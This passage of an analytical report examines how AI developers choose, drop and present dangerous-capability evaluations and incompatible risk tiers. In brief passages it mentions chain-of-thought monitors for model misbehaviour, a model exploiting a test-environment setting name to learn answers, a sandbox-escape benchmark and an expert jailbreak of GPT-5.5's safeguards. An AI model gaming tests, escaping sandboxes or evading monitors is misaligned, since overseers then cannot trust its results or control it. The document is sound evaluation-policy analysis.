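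Once a developer accepts that a model is dangerous without safeguards, its case for releasing the model depends on whether the safeguards work, not on low capability scores. The developer then has less reason to understate what the model can do, unless the model is close to the next capability tier.

### Who is compared with whom

Developers compare their models with rivals' more readily on general ability than on safety. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), checked which benchmark results the developers of seven leading models had reported. They had reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine well-known capability benchmarks, but only 5 on nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI. The institute cautions that developers also run safety tests internally, but rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

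This gap is weaker evidence of avoidance than it seems. Only four of the nine safety benchmarks produce dangerous capability scores: the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the hacking test Cybench, and the persuasion tests MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. The others measure things such as bias, factual accuracy or resistance to jailbreaks. The biology part of the Proxy was largely saturated by mid-2025, so a developer had a good reason to prefer a harder test. The table also seems to miss some results. It shows none for Grok 4.1, but the Future of Life Institute reports that the model's card includes both the Proxy and Cybench.

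A more precise test is whether companies name rivals when selling a model but stop naming them when describing its dangers. The results differed across three launches from 2026.

| Model | Rivals in launch or sales material | Comparisons in risk reporting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7, on CyberGym | Biology: human experts and GPT-5.4. Hacking: several other models. AI research: other GPT models |
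| Claude Mythos 5 series | OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, on the Mythos 5.2 product page | Anthropic's own Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, in the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a programming test | DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, on Moonshot's own hacking test |

The Mythos series fits the suspicion most closely. In its system card summary, Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the strongest in cybersecurity "of any model we have released", which doesn't compare them with other companies' models. Its product page for the next version included an OpenAI model in the sales table. Moonshot AI, by contrast, compared K3.1 Pro with a named rival on the same test it used to argue that the model was safe enough to release.

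OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 put the model's score on CyberGym, a public hacking test, next to Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute lists four kinds of internal hacking test in the GPT-5.5 system card, including simulated networks and a search for flaws in well-protected software, but not CyberGym. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.7 did include CyberGym, but compared the model only with Anthropic's own Opus 4.6. A reader of either card's hacking results would therefore have had to assemble the comparison that OpenAI gave customers on its launch page.

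Developers have practical reasons to compare a model with its predecessor. A developer can test its own older model with the safeguards off, but usually not a rival's. The comparison can also support a simple safety argument. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic pointed out that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed and released. If Fable 5 was safe enough, a model that is no more capable and has similar behaviour and safeguards should be too. A comparison with GPT-5.5 wouldn't have supported that argument, because Anthropic can't vouch for OpenAI's safeguards.

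Google DeepMind also compared Gemini 3.1 Pro only with other Gemini models on hacking and AI research. Meta compared Muse Spark with what it called a reference class of models. xAI reported that Grok 4.1's hacking results were similar to those of other frontier models and well below those of human experts.

A company that isn't in the lead has a good reason to make such comparisons, because releasing a model adds less danger if attackers can already get the same help from someone else's. Moonshot used the same reasoning when it said it wanted to avoid extending the frontier of hacking ability. The developer of the strongest model can't argue this way, because a comparison with rivals would show that its release does add something new. It therefore has the least to gain from naming rivals in a risk report, even though it has the most to gain from naming them in an advertisement.

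Practical difficulties are enough to explain why developers don't run private biology tests on competitors' models, but not why OpenAI left its CyberGym comparison out of GPT-5.5's risk tests. OpenAI already had both scores and could have added them in a sentence. It could reasonably answer that CyberGym uses old, known flaws, so its scores are weak evidence of whether a model meets the Critical threshold, but it still thought the comparison was informative enough to show to customers.

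## Why do tests disappear from one report to the next?

When a developer stops reporting a test it has used before, it has usually decided to, though it may leave a result out of a single system card by oversight. OpenAI has often dropped tests. In April 2025, its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* listed 11 tests of dangerous capabilities: four in biology, two in hacking and five in AI research. By the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* of September 2026, only three of them remained in OpenAI's risk assessment, all in biology.

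The two cards share none of OpenAI's own hacking tests, so a reader can't use the cards to measure how much its models improved from one to the next. Comparing OpenAI with a rival is even harder if the rival has been changing its tests too.

### How often advertised benchmarks change

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand every benchmark that 11 developers used to promote 139 models in their 2025 launch announcements. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were used by only one developer each, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, a maths contest called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

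Developers also changed their descriptions of what a benchmark measured. LiveCodeBench was built to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or agent skills, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Baack and colleagues conclude that advertised benchmarks work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for positioning a product. Their figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't show that developers drop tests when they score badly. More than a quarter of the benchmarks were new in 2025, so they had little time to appear twice. The study also covered models that generate images, audio and video, which need different tests.

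One of their findings suggests that quality doesn't decide whether a benchmark survives. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular set of expert questions. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the exam came after that report.

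Baack and colleagues left out system cards, and none of the benchmarks they found in the announcements dealt with bias, harm or safety. Their study therefore describes the problem only in marketing material. Dangerous capability tests appear mostly in system cards, where developers have more room for explanation.

### What OpenAI dropped

The table compares four of OpenAI's cards: the two already mentioned, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) from March, and the GPT-5.5 card from April. OpenAI published others in between, including the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July, so a test may have disappeared earlier than the date shown, and OpenAI may have explained a change elsewhere.

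| Gone by | What OpenAI dropped | What replaced it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Persuasion, as a whole category of risk | Nothing in the safety framework | OpenAI would handle it by other means |
| March 2026 | Long-form questions about making biological weapons | Probably TroubleshootingBench, on errors in laboratory protocols | Nearing saturation, according to the o3 card |
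| March 2026 | School- and college-level hacking puzzles | CVE-Bench, on attacking web applications; the professional-level puzzles stayed | Models had improved and OpenAI had invested in more rigorous tests |
| March 2026 | Job-interview questions, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer and PaperBench, all used to assess AI research skill | MLE-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A | The o3 card called the interview coding questions saturated; the March card gives no reason for the rest |
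| September 2026 | Monorepo-Bench (reproducing staff's code changes) and OpenAI-Proof Q&A (diagnosing OpenAI's own research problems) | Five tests of more realistic research tasks | The first was becoming saturated; the second contained some unsolvable problems |
| September 2026 | Professional-level hacking puzzles and CVE-Bench | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro, SRE-Bench and two internal tests | Saturated |
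| September 2026 | VulnLMP, a long search for flaws in real software | The same new tests, plus attacks that experts supervised | OpenAI preferred the replacements |
| September 2026 | Cyber Range, OpenAI's own simulated networks | No new range | None in the Astra card |
| September 2026 | Two tests of protein and DNA design | Three tests based on unpublished laboratory data | Both tests had flaws |

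The largest removal was of persuasion tests. OpenAI's framework had tracked how well models could change people's beliefs or get them to act, alongside weapons, hacking and autonomy. The o3 card was the first to follow the revised framework, which tracked only biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. These safeguards don't measure how persuasive a model is. The Future of Life Institute's comparison showed that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were still describing manipulation tests in 2026.

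A test can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI's virology questions are in all four cards, but by March 2026 OpenAI had switched from the single-answer format to the harder one, and the average human score used for comparison fell from 40% to 22.1%. In the Astra card, OpenAI changed how it scored ExploitBench, which raised results slightly. It also replaced the public marking program for SEC-bench Pro because the program sometimes misjudged which flaw a model had triggered. OpenAI disclosed both scoring changes, but a reader who copies numbers from successive cards into a chart could easily miss them.

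### When a test has nothing left to measure

The usual innocent explanation for dropping a test is saturation, which means that models already score close to the maximum. OpenAI ran 34 challenges from CVE-Bench. If one model can solve 97% of such challenges and another 99%, they will differ on average by less than one challenge out of 34, and chance could easily reverse their order. Running the test still costs money and takes staff time just before a launch.

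By 2026, a common complaint about hacking tests was that AI had outgrown them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater, co-founder of the security testing company Armadin, who said the company had concluded by late 2025 that the public tests were "totally saturated". Its AI agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. But Armadin had given those agents extra training and human expertise, and it sells a rival way of testing security. Newer public tests were also far from saturated. GPT-5.5-Cyber, for example, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym.

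Saturation also depends on how the tester scores attempts. On its hacking puzzles, OpenAI reported the chance that a model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. If a model solves each puzzle with probability p on any one attempt, its reported score is 1 − (1 − p)¹². A model that succeeds a quarter of the time scores 97%, and one that succeeds half the time scores almost exactly 100%. The second model is twice as reliable, which matters to an attacker, but the reported scores barely differ. OpenAI could have shown some of that difference by using results it already had to report single-attempt success rates.

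Cyber Range had a similar problem. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded in at least one of 16 trials, so even a model with a 10% chance per trial would pass about 81% of the time. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had passed 14 of the 15 scenarios, up from 11 for GPT-5.4. Only one scenario was left to pass, though the model may still have had plenty of room to improve how often it succeeded.

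OpenAI also uses "saturated" loosely. It said in April 2025 that the long-form weapons questions were reaching saturation, but the only result it gave in the text was that its models scored above 20% in every category. In the Astra card it considered retiring TroubleshootingBench for the same reason, although Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% if refusals count as successes. Some of the remaining questions may be faulty, which would put the real ceiling below 100%, but OpenAI doesn't mention this. A more likely explanation is that Astra had already passed the 36.4% that OpenAI uses as a warning level, so a higher score would no longer affect its decision about the High tier. The test could still help rank models, because a rival that scored 80% would clearly be ahead.

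The best evidence that OpenAI's explanation is sincere is that it stopped using tests on which its models looked good, which a company choosing tests only to look safe would have kept. By September 2026 it had dropped two tests of resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions that try to hijack a model) because recent models had saturated them. It had also introduced a harder jailbreak test to replace one on which o3 scored 97%.

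The March card has a less flattering example. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5 on two tests of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI said it would leave both tests out of future cards until it had fixed them. It blamed much of the decline on faulty grading and published the poor results along with its analysis.

### Four signs that separate saturation from concealment

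*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a developer may leave out a benchmark for strategic or financial reasons, not only because its model has saturated it. Four signs help distinguish these cases.

The most direct clue to why a developer dropped a test is whether the test still separated models, because saturation can't explain dropping one that did. A harder replacement test of the same skill is also reassuring, since a developer that wanted to avoid the measurement would have little reason to build a better one. An announced change is less suspicious than a silent one, especially if the developer publishes a final score. A developer gains most from dropping a test when its latest model scores just below a threshold that its next model might cross.

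| Dropped test | Did it still separate models? | Harder replacement? | Announced? | Last result just below a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Probably | No | Yes | Yes, one level below High |
| SWE-Lancer and PaperBench | Yes, in April 2025 | Partly | Not in the March 2026 card | No |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles and CVE-Bench | Very little | Yes | Yes | No, OpenAI already treated its models as High |
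| VulnLMP | Probably | Yes | Yes | No, Astra was rated Critical |
| Cyber Range | A little | No new range | Not in the Astra card | No, for the same reason |
| Protein and DNA design | Somewhat, but both had flaws | Yes | Yes, with final scores | No, far below |

The evidence on hacking is fairly favorable to OpenAI. It retired the older tests after it had begun treating its models as High, so the change couldn't have hidden that they had reached that tier. The replacements also made Astra look more dangerous. In the sessions that partly replaced VulnLMP, Astra broke into a well-protected browser after 29 hours and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. GPT-5.5 had never produced a complete working attack when tested on VulnLMP.

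Some of the new hacking tests may not last long because Astra already scores at or near the maximum. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench and solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Models have more room to improve on Sandbox Bench, an internal test of breaking out of restricted software environments, where Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

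Cyber Range is harder to judge. In March OpenAI had described it as one of three tests for the High threshold. In its September card, OpenAI announced that it was retiring the other two and didn't mention Cyber Range in its discussion of hacking. A silent change like this should raise suspicion, but OpenAI had little left to conceal, because it rated Astra Critical in the same card. It also continued to publish results from Irregular's tests of long attacks. OpenAI may already have explained the change in the July card.

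SWE-Lancer and PaperBench were far from saturated when OpenAI reported them for o3 and o4-mini. On SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs, o3 earned $86,100 of a possible $453,800. On PaperBench, which asks a model to reproduce published AI research, the better of the two models scored 24%. Later models may have nearly saturated both tests over the next 11 months. Even if they hadn't, OpenAI would have gained little by hiding the scores, because it judged that GPT-5.4 had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold for AI self-improvement. One of the replacements, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, was also much harder, with a best result of 8.33% in the March card.

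Both biology design tests were flawed. OpenAI had meant to hide the fact that each protein question had only one right answer, but it found that some versions of its model had learned this from the name of a setting in the test environment. The DNA test used another AI system's predictions to decide whether a design worked, so a model could score well by copying that system's mistakes. In the last results OpenAI published for these tests, Astra scored 0% on proteins and 11.3% on DNA, both slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

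However, the thresholds for these two tests also changed. In April 2026 OpenAI set the level of concern at 50% for proteins and at an 80% win rate over a standard design program for DNA. In September it wrote that it had used 30% and 90% "in the past". The changes made one test stricter and the other more lenient, and neither affected the outcome. But a new test always comes with a new threshold, which can make a model look further from danger even if the model hasn't changed. OpenAI called its thresholds for the three new biology tests preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 experts. Astra scored below all of them. For instance, it scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations affect a human protein, against a threshold of 0.60.

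The new tests also differ in how useful they are for ranking. Four of the hacking tests are public, so other developers can run them and compare their results with OpenAI's. The three biology tests rely on data that OpenAI's collaborators have not published, so rivals can't repeat them. This matches the earlier prediction that developers will rank themselves on skills that customers want and avoid ranking themselves on skills useful mainly for weapons. Keeping the biology data private also has a good scientific explanation, because unpublished data can't have leaked into a model's training, and publishing a test of how viruses enter cells might help someone misuse the answers. OpenAI had seen the drawback of public tests with ExploitBench, where Astra appeared to recall an old flaw from its training and used it to complete a task about a different flaw.

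Dropping the persuasion tests looks worst. OpenAI didn't claim that they were saturated, and it didn't replace them with harder ones. In February 2025 it had rated GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion, one level below High, and under the old framework it could not release a model that was still High after safeguards. Removing the category meant that no later model could be held back for being too persuasive. However, persuasion is harder to connect to a specific catastrophe than a weapon or a cyberattack is. OpenAI also announced the change publicly, so concealment is a poor description of it, but the company still gave up a commitment and readers lost the persuasion score.

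OpenAI publishes more about its tests than most developers do, so silent changes may be more common elsewhere. The signs may soon be more useful for AI research than for hacking, because OpenAI's models have not yet reached the High threshold for AI research. On a test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, GPT-5.5 scored about 50% and Astra 78%, which OpenAI said was still below its warning level for High. If OpenAI retired that test before its next model without a harder replacement, saturation would be a much less convincing excuse for dropping it than it was for the hacking puzzles.

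## Are incompatible risk scales a way to avoid comparison?

Even if developers kept the same tests for years, their risk tiers would be hard to compare because each company defines its own. Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Nine of the twelve companies set capability thresholds, but the thresholds cover different threats, and crossing them has different consequences.

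### Five developers, five scales

The companies also keep revising these documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached its ninth version in July. Meta now uses an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares with other companies' policies. OpenAI was rewriting its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). For Google DeepMind and xAI, the table gives the versions METR compared.

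| Developer and version | What the tiers measure | Where the threshold lies, using biological weapons as the example | What follows from crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | High: gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the laboratory engineering without people | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
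| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Ability to help make known or new chemical and biological weapons, opportunity for sabotage by AI, and ability to automate research. No hacking tier | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training. New weapons: replaces the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need | Known weapons: protections at least as strong as ASL-3, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards. New weapons: the same protections for more kinds of use |
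| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (as of December 2025) | Ability to aid misuse (weapons, hacking, manipulation), ability in machine-learning research, and misalignment | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI | Mitigations, with conditions for halting release or development |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework (2026) | Risk before safeguards and risk that remains after them | A high-risk category, which Muse Spark probably reached in chemistry and biology before safeguards | Release if the remaining risk is acceptable |
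| xAI, Risk Management Framework (as of December 2025) | Malicious use, including weapons and hacking, and loss of control | Numerical thresholds, with a heavy emphasis on benchmarks | Safeguards, with conditions for halting release but not development |

OpenAI's High rating describes what a model can do, while Anthropic's ASL-3 describes the safeguards applied to a model. ASL once covered both capabilities and safeguards, but Anthropic restricted it to safeguards in October 2024. Knowing that an OpenAI model is rated High and an Anthropic model is under ASL-3 therefore isn't enough to rank them, even roughly.

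The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools, so a rival's release can't lower the model's rating. Under Meta's previous framework, the rating depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model could drop a tier when a competitor released an equally capable one, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker.

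In biology, for example, a reader can learn little by comparing the labels. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the company's critical levels, whereas Meta thought Muse Spark was probably high-risk before safeguards and OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High. Gemini may be worse at the relevant tasks, or Google may set a higher threshold.

A single tier can also cover a wide range of ability. OpenAI has treated GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as High in hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes results from Irregular on a set of 11 long attack scenarios. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of attempts on average, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response but kept the High label, which resembles the vague "at least 50" in the earlier worked example. But OpenAI also published the numbers, so readers of the card could see the difference.

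Anthropic's scale is unusual because it has no tier for hacking, although METR had listed cyber operations among the threats covered by the previous version. Omitting them may not free Anthropic from any legal duty, since the company handles laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) also published a legal framework in May and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. A thorough comparison of the two companies would therefore involve at least four documents.

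### One tester, two descriptions

In spring 2026 AISI gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview the same hacking tests. On expert-level tasks GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error, as The Decoder reported. These percentages are consistent with each model attempting 21 tasks five times, in which case GPT-5.5's lead would be three successful attempts out of 105. Both models also completed The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, at least once, and averaged about 22 steps per attempt.

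AISI's results for the two models have appeared in several places, and the figures vary:

| Source of the AISI results | GPT-5.5, expert tasks | Mythos Preview, expert tasks | GPT-5.5, full network attack | Mythos Preview, full network attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report on each model | 66.7% | 73% | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Side-by-side comparison | 71.4% | 68.6% | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Later update | – | – | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10, with a newer checkpoint |

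The first row combines the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s page on Mythos Preview with the results in OpenAI's system card. The last row comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* On expert tasks, Mythos Preview leads by about six points in the first row and trails by about three in the second. OpenAI gave a margin of 15.9 points either way for its 66.7%, so neither lead means much.

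AISI also concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks. Its conclusion about Mythos Preview was nearly the same, though less tentative. But the developers described their models very differently.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High but below Critical. The model had spent days searching heavily protected software for flaws and found some promising ones, but had not turned any into a complete attack without help. OpenAI treated this result as evidence for the High rating and against the Critical one. It then released the model widely, with monitors that blocked the riskiest requests. Vetted security professionals could apply for fewer restrictions.

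Anthropic gave Mythos Preview no hacking tier because its policy didn't have one. It restricted access to selected organisations, largely because of the model's hacking skill, but according to a footnote in the system card, this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. A reader who compared only tiers would think OpenAI's model was more dangerous at hacking than Anthropic's, but would reach the opposite conclusion by comparing only release decisions.

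Both companies' decisions may still have been reasonable. AISI's tests were becoming too easy to show differences between the two models. Six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Under a tight limit on computing, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time. The newer Mythos checkpoint also finished the industrial range, Cooling Tower, which GPT-5.5 had failed to finish. The models may therefore have differed in ways that the headline figures didn't show.

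The release decisions also depended on safeguards. AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's protections on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated the protections, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Wide release therefore depended partly on OpenAI's report that this version blocked every serious jailbreak its other outside testers had found and verified. The Decoder raised the possibility, which it attributed to critics, that Anthropic held its model back because it was short of computing power.

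OpenAI's card offers at most a hint that developers avoid direct comparison. It gives the highest recorded success on the network attack as 3 of 10 but doesn't say that Mythos Preview achieved it. On its launch page the same day, OpenAI did name an Anthropic model next to its own CyberGym score. The omission in the card may instead reflect a preference by AISI to keep other companies' models anonymous in a report about GPT-5.5.

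### What "cannot rule out" means

A developer sometimes applies the protections of a higher tier while saying only that it "cannot rule out" that its model has crossed the threshold.

The phrase makes sense because thresholds describe what could happen in the world, such as a science graduate building a biological weapon with a model's help. Nobody can safely test that directly, so developers use substitutes, such as virology questions or supervised planning exercises, which can leave a lot of doubt. Poor results rule the ability out and overwhelming results would establish it, but many results fall in between.

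The developer's rules then set the burden of proof. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required the company to make the case that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model might have crossed it.

According to Samadi, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for them, though it had not determined that the model definitely had. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

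Anthropic accepted the burdens of the higher tier when it could easily have avoided them by declaring the model safe. That counts against the cynical reading that the wording let the company act on a worrying result without telling regulators it had built a model that could advise on weapons. OpenAI faced similar doubt that spring about o3's biology results and kept the model below High. The two labels may depend more on how each company handles doubt than on which model knew more biology.

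Anthropic decided what the tier required as well as whether to use it. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May, the same month as the ASL-3 release. It removed sophisticated insiders, and insiders working under pressure from a state, from the list of potential thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under state pressure. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the main danger in biology came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees were in a position to steal the model. But Anthropic had to meet the standard within days, so it had an obvious interest in how demanding it was.

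Sometimes a developer does rule out an ability, but on evidence it admits is weak. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that such decisions needed assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage to avoid relying on those assessments alone. Two months later it reached the same conclusion about Mythos Preview, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

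A developer may also use the phrase only temporarily. OpenAI used it to describe Astra's hacking ability in August 2026, then assigned the Critical rating outright less than a month later.

### Who decides when a model has crossed

There are good reasons for the scales to differ. Companies began writing them in 2023, before there was an agreed list of threats, and they still disagree about which threats to include. Google DeepMind tracks manipulation, which OpenAI has dropped, and Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems in a position to commit sabotage. Some tiers are also meant to describe the risk of releasing a model, which depends on who can use it and what protections it has.

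Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one company's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. That would be an odd proposal from a company that wanted to protect its private scale, but it has little effect on Anthropic until someone appoints those third parties.

The case against the companies is that they leave too much to their own judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without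 a measurable condition, and most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development.

Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks worked better as tools for a company's own planning than as promises that outsiders could check. They accepted that low scores might be natural in such a young field. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. But for analysing and evaluating risk, the part that includes thresholds, even that company would have scored only 39%, the lowest figure for any part. This suggests the industry doesn't yet know how to write good thresholds, which supports the innocent explanation for incompatible scales. The scores rate the written frameworks, not the companies' conduct, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026.

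Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to tell an honest revision from one made to avoid reaching a threshold. The policy sets the threshold at the point where AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or where AI progress doubles its speed for reasons that probably include automated research. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the speed, they would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

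Anthropic clarified this definition on 2 April 2026, five days before it announced Mythos Preview, and revised it again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. For example, the threshold would not be met if AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it. Anthropic argues that the trend would then probably continue rather than accelerate, and it is most worried about acceleration. The argument is reasonable, but under this definition a model could transform research inside the company without triggering the tier. Anthropic records each change in a public log, so outsiders can at least object.

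OpenAI has faced a similar complaint. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the High threshold for hacking vague and the Critical one "extremely high". But OpenAI judged in 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, so the company could not rely on that threshold being out of reach to avoid the strictest duties.

The scales don't match because the frameworks were developed separately, but that doesn't explain why developers have done so little to help readers convert between them. A company could keep its own tiers and still publish the result that would move a model up a tier, or show where it thinks a rival's model would fall on its scale. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to use measurable tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. This should make each scale easier to read, but each company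 still chooses its own tiers.

### Duties that depend on rivals

Some frameworks depend on comparisons between companies. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets it adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing one with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar model. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* adds that the company promised to make any adjustments cautiously.

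To use this clause, OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor's model was as dangerous as a High or Critical model of its own. It couldn't rely on the competitor's label, which would come from a different scale, if the competitor used one at all. OpenAI would have to rate the model itself, and it would benefit from giving it a high rating.

Anthropic's policy addresses competition differently. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that the original version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

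Anthropic's firmest promises to delay now apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research, and only in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

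Both promises apply only when Anthropic can tell how capable or how safe its rivals' models are, and the policy says Anthropic often won't have enough information to do that. Incompatible scales could therefore leave Anthropic with fewer duties than a common scale would, whether or not anyone intended this. The policy also says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't specify what result would make Anthropic do so.

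## What happens when outsiders publish the ranking?

Developers' risk scales don't convert into one another, but an outside tester can run the same test on every company's models and publish the results by name. A company then can't avoid comparison by leaving a result out of its system card. Britain's AISI has come close to doing this for hacking, although it withheld the names at first.

### From colour names to product names

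In May 2024, AISI published its first technical results, covering five publicly available language models (AISI, 2024). It called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, so readers couldn't tell which company had built each one. The post otherwise had most of the information needed for a ranking. Each model had three attempts at each of 83 hacking puzzles meant for school students and 12 meant for university students, and the best models solved more than half of the easier set. Green was a weak agent with loose safeguards. It completed fewer than 10% of a set of short software tasks, compared with 20–40% for Purple and Blue, and it complied with up to 28% of a private set of harmful questions before anyone tried to jailbreak it.

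The post gave no reason for the anonymity. AISI sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model, so the companies knew more about their positions than their customers did. The anonymity may have been weak, because a rival could have run the public puzzles on the public models and guessed some of the names.

AISI has named models in some publications and not in others. Its list of posts shows that in November and December 2024 it published joint evaluations with its American counterpart of two named models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A year later, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) left names out again. The report aimed to show broad trends and "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Its charts track the best score so far without identifying the model or developer. It even compares two unnamed models released six months apart, one of which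 took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other.

AISI said in the same report that it withheld details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. That could also be a reason not to name the model that was easier to jailbreak, since attackers would know which one to target, but it is a weaker reason for leaving names off a chart of how well models answer chemistry questions.

Four months later AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview by name, and in May it published results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same network attack. AISI doesn't seem to have explained the change. One plausible reason is that the developers had already announced that these models were exceptionally good at hacking, so anonymity would have protected little. AISI may also have thought that defenders urgently needed specific warnings.

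### Open and closed models on The Last Ones

By July 2026, AISI was comparing named models from several companies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. AISI tested GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, then looked for the closed models that each most resembled. This let AISI rank the models and estimate how many months the open-weight ones lagged behind.

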